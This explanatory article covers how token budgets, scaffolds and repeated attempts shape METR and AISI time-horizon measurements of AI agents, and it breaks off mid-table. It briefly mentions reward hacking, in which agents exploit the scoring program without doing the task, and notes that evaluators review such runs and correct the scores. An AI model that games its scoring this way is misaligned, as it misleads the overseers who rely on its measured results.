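# Inference cost and compute budgets in measuring AI agents' time horizons

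## What does a time horizon measure, and where does spending enter?

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can do by how long the same tasks take humans. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, step by step, with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts a chosen success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a human expert two hours.

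The measure comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave people and agents the same software tasks and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, both OpenAI models. The chart of this growth became well known outside the field. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit it with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development.

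Running an agent costs money, and an agent that is allowed to spend more on a task has more room to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. A longer time horizon could therefore come from a better model, higher spending, or both. Most people read the chart as showing that models are getting better, and they may well be right, but we can't tell from the horizon alone how much each factor contributed.

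### Human hours, not machine hours

A time horizon is measured in the time a human would take, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for two hours. According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary a lot with the company serving the model and with the setup.

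The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon reflects both chance within a task and fixed differences between tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 (horizon about 2 hours 17 minutes) succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that changed from run to run on the rest. The distinction matters when someone pays for repeated attempts.

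METR does not count a set of separate short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Without that rule, someone with a large enough budget could reach almost any time horizon by running many agents in parallel.

Time horizons are measured in the working time of a skilled newcomer, such as a freelance contractor who has never seen the project. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the code's maintainers. An hour of time horizon is an hour of the contractor's time, so any comparison with human wages is also based on the contractor's time.

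### From timed humans to a fitted curve

METR's task suite as of early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come from HCAST, a set of varied software tasks that ranged from one minute to 30 hours in the original paper; RE-Bench, a few eight-hour problems in machine learning research; and a set of tasks that take seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom GPU code that makes a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

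METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and typically collects around four attempts. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Timings are much scarcer for long tasks, and when METR released the suite in January 2026, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

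METR staff next try the new model on a small development set of tasks and fix any technical problems. They then launch six independent runs on every task in a separate test set. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR converts it to a pass or fail using a threshold set at human performance. People also review runs flagged for reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the scores. METR uses the six runs to estimate a success rate rather than picking the best one.

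The final step is to fit a curve for each agent, giving the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as task length t grows. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as a logistic function of log h − log t, so equal ratios of task length count as equal steps. At t = h the fraction t/h equals 1, so the curve gives 50% whatever b is.

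If b = 1 and the horizon is two hours, the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, on half-hour tasks (t = h/4), 50% on two-hour tasks, and 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, on eight-hour tasks (t = 4h). This slope is fairly realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was 4 to 6 times shorter than the one at 50%, and b = 1 gives a ratio of 4.

When b = 1, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal h/t, so doubling the horizon doubles the odds at every task length. If the horizon starts at two hours, the success rate on a two-hour task rises from 50% to 67%. A fairly modest change in the success rate can therefore look large when expressed as a horizon. A larger budget would double the horizon if it turned one in six of the two-hour runs from failure to success and improved the odds by the same factor on tasks of every other length.

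Time horizon estimates for single models are imprecise. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Much of the error is also shared, because every model is tested on the same tasks. Comparing two agents, or the same agent before and after a budget increase, is therefore safer than relying on either horizon alone.

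Equal ratios on the horizon scale also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Anyone who credits a tenfold gain to extra spending should say where in the range it happened.

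### The current trend

Growth in time horizons has sped up since the first paper. On the 1.1 suite, METR measured a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The suite then began to have too few tasks that were hard enough for newer models, and by May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the results, partly from reporting by The Information. The horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working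 week. The new suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones, and their human times are mostly estimates.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the original seven months. If spending per task had grown nearly as fast, the chart could largely reflect higher spending, and most readers would be misinterpreting it.

### Tokens, prices and scaffolds

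Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. Token counts are a convenient but rough proxy for inference compute, since a large model does more computation per token than a small one. The same number of tokens can therefore require very different amounts of compute and cost very different amounts of money.

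A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the program that turns it into an agent. The scaffold sends the model the task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the transcript, and sends the whole transcript back for the next step. METR chooses among several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, after seeing how a model behaves on the development tasks.

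The length of a run is a poor guide to its price because the model rereads the transcript at every step, so cost can grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, 500 of them written by the model, at made-up prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Over 100 steps, the model reads about 10 million tokens and writes 50,000, for a total of roughly $20. Over 200 steps, it reads about 40 million and writes 100,000, for roughly $81, or about four times as much. Many providers discount text the model has already read, and scaffolds can shorten old parts of the transcript, so the real growth is often slower.

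The scaffold can also change the result directly. When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it tested five models in both on the older task suite. With the move to Inspect, the estimated time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference in scores was statistically significant only for o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better in Vivaria. On the newer suite, METR tested three models in both, and each model's two estimates were within three minutes of each other. Differences of that size are too small to explain a trend in which time horizons double several times a year.

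### Where the evaluator sets the spending

Whoever runs the evaluation decides, on purpose or by default, how much an agent can spend. The decision comes in at several places:

- The reasoning setting. Many models have a control for how much they write to themselves before they act, and a higher setting means more tokens at each step.
- The token budget, the most tokens an agent may use in one attempt.
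- The number of attempts. Six runs cost six times as much as one, but they raise the measured success only if the agent gets credit for the best of them.
- The time limit. A model produces only so many tokens a minute, so a limit on hours is also a loose limit on tokens.
- Compute for experiments. An agent whose task is to train a classifier needs processors to train it on, and that bill is separate from the one for tokens.

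When one of these limits stops a run, the run counts as a failure, because the scoring program checks for a working solution and an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through has usually not produced one. The data used to fit the curve don't show whether an agent failed for lack of tokens or lack of skill.

A tighter token budget can have a large effect on the horizon. An agent with plenty of tokens might succeed on half of all two-hour tasks. If a tighter budget cuts off one in five of those successes, its success rate drops to 40%. With b = 1, and if the odds of success fall by the same factor on tasks of every length, the horizon drops from two hours to 80 minutes, even though the model is unchanged. Long tasks tend to need more tokens than short ones, so a real limit would probably reduce success most on long tasks, where the newest models' horizons lie.

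To avoid this, METR picks a scaffold that suits the model and fixes spurious failures before the main runs. Each run has a token limit and a time limit, but METR checks afterwards whether the token budget was sufficient. Together, these steps amount to measuring the model's best performance regardless of cost. An agent that completes a task scores a full success even if it spent more than a human would have been paid to do it.

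That is a sensible thing to measure if the worry is what someone willing to pay could do with a model. It is less useful to an employer deciding whether to hire a person. It also depends heavily on what counts as a "sufficient" budget. A budget is clearly sufficient when it lies on a plateau, the range of budgets over which more tokens no longer noticeably raise the measured horizon. Below the plateau, the measured horizon depends on the budget as well as the model, and only runs at several budgets can show where the plateau begins.

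## How far does the horizon move when an agent may use more tokens?

An agent succeeds within a token budget only if it can solve the task and finishes before the tokens run out. For a task that takes a human a time t, and a budget of B tokens, the chance of success is

p(t, B) = p(t) × F(B | t)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent would solve task t with no token limit, and F(B | t) is the chance that a successful run needs at most B tokens. The budget B is on the plateau if F(B | t) is close to 1 for every task in the suite.

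Below the plateau, long tasks usually lose the most successes. The table shows this for a made-up agent that has a four-hour horizon when tokens are unlimited (and b = 1, as in the earlier examples). Its solving runs need a median of 1 million tokens for each hour the task would take a human. Twice the median is enough for 80% of these runs, and half the median is enough for 20%. The share of solving runs that fit within a budget of B tokens is F = 1/(1 + (m/B)²), where m is the median need.

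| Human time | Success with no limit | Solving runs that fit in 2M tokens | Success at 2M | Solving runs that fit in 10M tokens | Success at 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 98% | 93% | nearly 100% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% | 64% | 99% | 79% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 20% | 10% | 86% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 2% | under 1% | 28% | 6% |

With a limit of 2 million tokens, this agent keeps almost all of its successes on 15-minute tasks but loses four-fifths of those on four-hour tasks. The task length at which it succeeds half the time drops from four hours to about 1 hour 24 minutes. That length is about 3 hours 15 minutes with a limit of 10 million tokens, and within a few minutes of four hours with 50 million. The 80% horizon falls less, from an hour to about 36 minutes at the 2 million limit, because it depends on shorter tasks, which mostly fit in the budget.

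The formula assumes that the agent works the same way whatever its budget. This holds when an evaluator runs the agent with a large budget and then rescores the run as if the limit had been lower. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in cybersecurity, favours this kind of comparison because the model, the benchmark and the run all stay the same.

But an agent that knew it had only 2 million tokens might try the quick approach first or skip some checks. In a 2026 comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that METR's curves show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early, so they probably understate the best it could do at each cost. The true effect of a tight budget may therefore be smaller than it appears in recounted runs.

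### METR's software tasks

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, its token limits hardly mattered. Kwa and colleagues plotted success against token cost and found that every model in the chart did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below the limit. The chart didn't include o3 and o4-mini, two of the newest models in the study.

The failed runs suggest why the curves flattened. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 in only 2. But in 16 of its runs, o1 abandoned the task early or submitted an answer without checking it. More tokens don't help an agent that keeps repeating a failed action or has already submitted its answer. Kwa and colleagues also wrote that their scaffolds made fairly limited use of inference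 compute, so a different scaffold might have raised the plateau.

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a chart of time horizon against cost, with a curve for each model, one for humans, and both axes on a log scale. The philosopher Toby Ord later annotated the chart in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. The human curve is close to a straight line, since paying someone for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task. The models' curves climb and then flatten. Some of the token prices seem to have been estimates, but a wrong price would only shift a curve left or right without changing its shape.

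A July 2026 note on capability metrics (METR, 2026) draws the same contrast. Its author expects agents' curves to flatten more than humans' on most tasks today, but says this could change.

METR reused each model's runs to calculate the points on such a chart. It runs each model under one large limit, then picks a lower cutoff, counts every run that hadn't finished by then as a failure, and recalculates the horizon. Repeating this at many cutoffs produces the curve. METR explained the method in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The report has a similar chart with tokens in place of dollars.

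Some of the curves jump at the right-hand end because some agents keep working until the scaffold reminds them that they are about to run out of tokens. A run counts as a success only once the agent submits its solution, so when these agents submit after the reminder, a group of successes is recorded at about the same point. If an agent has a working solution after 3 million tokens, spends 6 million more rechecking it and submits when the reminder comes, the chart shows a success at 9 million.

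The flat stretch before a jump is therefore misleading. Ord takes the jump to mean that the model was still making progress during that stretch, which is plausible, though the agent may have finished some of those solutions before the curve went flat. According to Ord, METR originally published the GPT-5 chart to show that METR might have stopped the model before a true plateau.

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had used up to then, partly because the interface couldn't return several candidate replies to one request and the scaffold therefore used more tokens per action. METR found that the model used its tokens productively but that the effect was modest beyond 5 million, and concluded that the models on the chart were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets. It also warned against comparing token counts between models, because their interfaces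 and scaffolds differed.

Other choices changed the estimate substantially. The estimated horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. When METR dropped seven tasks it had identified as problematic, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting reward hacks as successes raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, it fell below an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. For this model, the scaffold probably mattered much more than whether the budget was 5 or 32 million tokens.

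METR (2026) said in a January note on the limits of time horizons that a single estimate usually has an error of about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. METR's curves avoid much of that error because they recount the same runs, so they can show a plateau even when its height is uncertain.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much larger effects in cybersecurity. It and the security company Irregular published the first results in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organization ran models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

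Both old and new models gained from the larger budgets, but the new ones kept improving at higher budgets. They made good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators typically allowed. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, with no plateau for the newer models in the range tested. A run with the 50 million token limit cost about $10 on average, so the low limits in common use saved little money per run.

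AISI nevertheless kept a much lower limit, 2.5 million tokens, for its estimates of cyber time horizons. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that a fixed limit makes results comparable over time, and that without one the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Using this limit, AISI had estimated in February that 80% cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It warned that the limit understated what the models could do.

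AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) measured how much the horizon grows with a larger token budget. It recalculated success rates at different token limits, much as METR had done, and fitted a horizon at each limit. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

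These gains are well outside METR's usual factor of two. The larger budget is 20 times the smaller one. If token needs rose in proportion to human time and every failure came from running out of tokens, horizons would also rise about twentyfold. They rose only sixfold and sevenfold, so some of the failures at 2.5 million tokens must have had other causes.

The 14-hour figure is weakly supported. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took humans 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so the figure is an extrapolation beyond the data unless AISI has since added longer tasks. Experts had estimated the human times for most of the suite, and AISI had timed people on just over a third of it. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better supported because both figures are well within the range of task lengths.

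#### Token needs and task length

The July study also tested the assumption behind the table above. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. That minimum rose with the time a human needs for the task as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. An exponent of 1 would mean that a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens.

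AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour, and billions for a week. These are best taken as very rough guides, since the jump from thousands to millions is steeper than the exponent implies for a 60-fold increase in task length.

Part of the pattern could come from AISI's choice of the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. Easy tasks have more successful runs to choose from, so their minimum is likely to be lower than that of hard tasks, even if the typical run uses the same number of tokens. This probably doesn't explain the whole relationship, which spans tasks from minutes to many hours.

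Individual tasks can be far from the trend. AISI's six longest tasks would each take an expert a working day or more, yet GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a fairly small limit of 2.5 million tokens. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. By contrast, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. That task is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

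#### Newer models gain more

AISI found that a larger token budget increased newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which made the trend line steeper. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, this means the horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget, instead of every 67 to 91.

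A larger token budget can steepen the trend in time horizons if it helps newer models more than older ones. Suppose a hypothetical older model has a horizon of 15 minutes at the low budget and 30 minutes at the high one, while a frontier model released a year later goes from 2 hours to 14. Over that year, the horizon grew eightfold (three doublings) at the low budget and 28-fold (4.8 doublings) at the high one. The trend is therefore 60% steeper at the high budget, even though both comparisons use the same two models.

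The choice of models affects the estimated doubling time for cyber horizons about as much as the token budget does. AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months and The Decoder's of 67 to 91 days both come from runs with 2.5 million tokens, but the first covers models since late 2024 and the second covers only models from the past year. A quoted doubling time should therefore come with both the budget and the period.

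A low limit can also change which model looks better. Ord notes that on METR's token chart, o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 at small budgets, but both overtake it with more tokens. AISI's curves mostly keep their order and spread apart as the budget grows, so a tight budget more often shrinks a newer model's measured lead than reverses the ranking. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

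### Beyond cybersecurity

AISI's time horizons cover only cyber tasks. For other fields, it has success rates at different budgets, published in June 2026 in the technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks. They added AISI's data on two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

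All the models on the public benchmarks used the same simple scaffold. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, a step called compaction. The agent could keep submitting new answers, and a run counted as a success from its first correct one, so the curves never fall, even if the agent later changes a right answer to a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without.

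The table compares the top of the usual budget range for each public benchmark with the study's limit. The last column adjusts each gain for the size of the budget increase, since going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is a much smaller step than going from 1 to 10 million.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
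| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixes to real code) | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The raw gains in software engineering are small, but only SWE-Bench Pro performance is nearly flat. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the 10 million token limit. The usual budgets for both benchmarks are already large, and much of the benefit comes before the top of the usual range. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it rests on 12 tasks and varied widely between models.

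All ten models that AISI tested on its shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving.

McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models' advantage came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. The newer models also used fewer output tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, but this gain was less consistent. A new model can thus use fewer tokens on a task that its predecessor could already do and still need a larger token budget to show its full horizon, because the tasks at the edge of its ability are longer.

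### When is a plateau real?

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the token limit. In practice, they check whether the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. This test is strict because one extra point near the 50% mark lengthens the horizon by only about 4%, if b = 1 and the odds of success rise by the same factor on tasks of every length.

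A flat curve doesn't mean that the model has reached its limit, because many runs end long before the agent runs out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a second model judged that the agent had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and 94% on FrontierMath ended this way. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens instead, which fits with the curves there still rising.

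If nearly every failed run ends early, raising the limit can't change the result much. The plateau is real for that agent, but it may be a poor guide to what the model could do if the scaffold pushed it to try something different. The same applies to o1, which tended to give up in METR's 2025 tests. An evaluator can therefore start by checking how many of the failed runs hit the limit. If many did, the budget was probably too small. If almost none did, an evaluator who wants a higher score should work on the scaffold before paying for more tokens.

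Limited memory can also flatten a curve. A model can read only so much text at once (200,000 tokens for the smallest context window in the AISI study), so an agent with a budget of millions of tokens must drop or summarise its earlier work. AISI needed compaction to make budgets of 50 million tokens usable. But with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that a simple scaffold with automatic compaction seemed to do worse than its usual scaffold, perhaps because METR had spent far less time refining the simple one.

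Compaction doesn't seem to fully solve the problem. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), after the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than they would have by restarting from scratch many times. Human experts in the same programming contests instead got growing returns from extra effort. This suggests that at least some of the plateau comes from how today's agents handle long runs, and that better memory could move it.

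Sometimes extra tokens stop helping because the agent has little left to solve. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest model levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so at a low score, probably because it lacked the skill to go further, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. METR checked whether its own suite had this limit by combining the best agent's result on each task. The combination had a horizon of about 10 hours, far above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, so that model hadn't run out of tasks to solve. Taking the best result on each task favours lucky agents and biases the figure upwards, but the gap is large.

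On some tasks, extra tokens help little. All six models on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with token use, but on BOTS v1, where agents investigate an attack from its traces, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with relatively few tokens, and runs that used more didn't necessarily do better. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

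This may be part of why AISI's cyber curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, while METR's software curves flattened around 5 million. But METR's software tasks also let agents run and test code, so this can't fully explain the difference. The models also differ. METR's last token chart is for a model released in November 2025, just as AISI began to see newer models make use of much larger budgets.

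Task length probably matters too. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of under three hours, and a few million tokens are often enough for tasks of that length. But AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks in MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. METR's plateau at 5 million tokens is therefore weak evidence about how many tokens an agent with a horizon of a working week would need.

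## What do repeated attempts add?

An evaluator who has run an agent several times on the same task can use the results in three ways. The first is to average them, as METR does, so a task with three successes in six runs counts as 50%. More runs make the average more precise but don't push it up. METR's main page gives six runs per task, while its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives eight as typical.

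The evaluator can instead count a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds. The share of tasks solved this way is called pass@k. Another option, best-of-k, is to choose one of the k runs and submit it. Both can score well above a single run, at about k times the cost, and both need a way to recognise a correct answer. For pass@k, the evaluator's scoring program does this, so an agent gets credit even if it couldn't have told which of its answers was right. For best-of-k, a test, a model or a person has to choose without the answer key.

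### Four tries at a 50% task

If an agent has a chance p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent had a 50% chance of solving every task on each try, it would solve 94% of them within four independent tries (1 − 1/16). An agent with a two-hour horizon would solve a smaller share of two-hour tasks, because its 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary in how hard they are for it.

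In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solves that last third half the time, its average success rate is still 50%. Four tries per task would raise the success rate on the last third from 50% to 94% but change nothing on the others, for a total of 1/3 + (1/3 × 15/16), or 65%. Even unlimited tries would reach only 67%. The correlation between attempts in this example is 2/3, where 0 means independent attempts and 1 means that every attempt at a task ends the same way.

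The 65% depends on rough assumptions. If success rates on the varying third were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, four tries would reach 60%. But an agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing six runs in a row, so some of the "always fail" tasks are probably hard rather than impossible. More tries would slowly solve a few of them. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the easy problems run out, solving each new one often takes exponentially more compute.

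A pass@4 horizon is the task length at which four tries include a success half the time. If attempts are independent, each needs only a 16% chance, and with b = 1 the agent has that chance on tasks 5.3 times as long as its horizon. With the split into thirds, four tries add about 15 percentage points, so each attempt needs a 35% chance, which the agent has at 1.8 times its horizon. (This assumes that a third of the longer tasks would also vary.)

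| Assumption about GPT-5's attempts | Success in four tries on tasks of 2 h 17 min | pass@4 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 50% chance on every task | 94% | about 12 hours |
| A third always succeed, a third always fail, a third succeed half the time | 65% | about 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Every task either always succeeds or always fails | 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the gain from four attempts equals nearly nine months of progress in the first row and about three months in the second.

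Results from studies that report both numbers are much closer to the second row. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) tested agents on research code. Five tries raised GPT-4o from 35.3% to 48.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31.8% to 42.2%. If the tries had been independent and the tasks equally hard, the results would have been 89% and 85%. In *UniCode* (2025), which tested single-shot coding rather than agents, o4-mini rose from 66.1% with one try to 79.8% with four, and levelled off at 83.5% after eight. These models are old, but *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) also found a moderate gain with somewhat newer agents. Going from one attempt to four raised their pass@k by about half on average across search, coding, reasoning and tool use.

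Evaluators can calculate pass@4 from runs they already have. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, recommend calculating it for each task before averaging, because putting the average success rate into the formula repeats the 94% mistake. For one task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain a success. If one of six runs succeeded, 10 of the 15 groups include it, so the estimate is 67%.

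Milletarì and Kundu also show that retries can substitute for a better model. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, before and after extra reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks in five scenarios. The training raised single-attempt success by 4 to 15 points, depending on the scenario. With five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it was almost gone. The training seems mainly to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. Someone able to run five attempts and check them would have gained little from it. If this holds for other models, part of the growth in time horizons comes from reliability that a user could also have achieved with retries.

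### Recognising the right answer

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap in its title as pass@k minus the success rate of the selected answer. The gap is zero when the check used to select the answer is perfect.

Consider a check that accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in five, and an agent that submits the first answer to pass. On a task it solves half the time, four independent tries succeed 81% of the time instead of 94%. On a task it solves 10% of the time, they succeed 26% of the time instead of 34%. With more and more tries, pass@k on the harder task approaches 100%, but success after selection can't go above

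p / (p + f(1 − p))

where f is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts. For p = 10% and f = 20%, this limit is 36%. On a task the agent can never solve, four tries produce an accepted wrong answer 59% of the time, compared with 20% for one try. A flawed check therefore does the most damage on tasks well beyond the agent's horizon, where nearly all the answers are wrong.

Agents have been poor judges of their own work. Li and colleagues had them rate each attempt, compare attempts in pairs, or choose the majority answer. All three methods fell short of pass@k, and in some cases results got worse with more attempts. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked worse than having the models judge themselves. The newest models in the study are from 2025, and later ones may be better judges.

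Selection works much better when the task comes with a precise score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents built predictive models, and picking the best model by its score on the evaluation data worked almost as well as picking it by its score on the hidden test data. The noise in the scores was about a twentieth of the spread between runs. Even so, the gain was small. On a scale of classifier quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, picking the best of three attempts raised the median result by 0.008, and picking the best of ten raised it by 0.014. The extra attempts mostly protected against a bad run.

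A precise score can still be misleading. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that develop control policies for robots, kept the attempt with the best validation score out of three. That attempt was often the one that had overfitted, meaning it did well on the validation cases but less well on new ones.

A pass@k horizon is most informative when checking a result is easy and reliable. An attacker, for example, can find out whether an exploit works by running it. But a company that asks an agent for a large software change may not discover a mistake for months, so a single-attempt horizon is probably a better guide for that company.

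### One long run or several short ones?

With a fixed budget, each extra attempt makes the others shorter. One advantage of splitting the budget is that it avoids the later steps of a long run, which cost more than the early ones. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that an agent's cost on a programming problem grew almost quadratically with the number of model calls. Beyond some run length, starting again can therefore be a better use of money than continuing.

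At the made-up prices used earlier, $81 buys either one 200-step run or four 100-step runs. If each short run has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of the four succeeds 76% of the time, so the long run is better only if its success rate is above 76%. But if the agent always solves the same 30% of tasks in 100 steps and never solves the rest, the extra short runs add nothing, and the long run is better if it solves more than 30% of tasks.

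#### Infrathon

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on long engineering tasks. Its 25 tasks involve speeding up or improving the software that trains and runs AI models. Eleven cover single operations on a graphics processor (GPU), five cover components and nine cover whole systems. Agents had 12 hours for an operation and 24 hours for anything larger. They could submit solutions throughout and see their scores on a private test. If they tried to finish early, the scaffold prompted them to continue.

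For the comparison, Hu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six of the tasks, two at each level. Each model did one full-length run, two half-length runs and four quarter-length runs per task, and the best private score counted. The last column of the table comes from the main experiment, which covered six models and all 25 tasks.

| Task level | Full run | Quarter run | Best of four quarter runs, as a share of the full run's score | Median time to reach 90% of the final score |
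|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 12 hours | 3 hours | 102.6% | about 3 hours |
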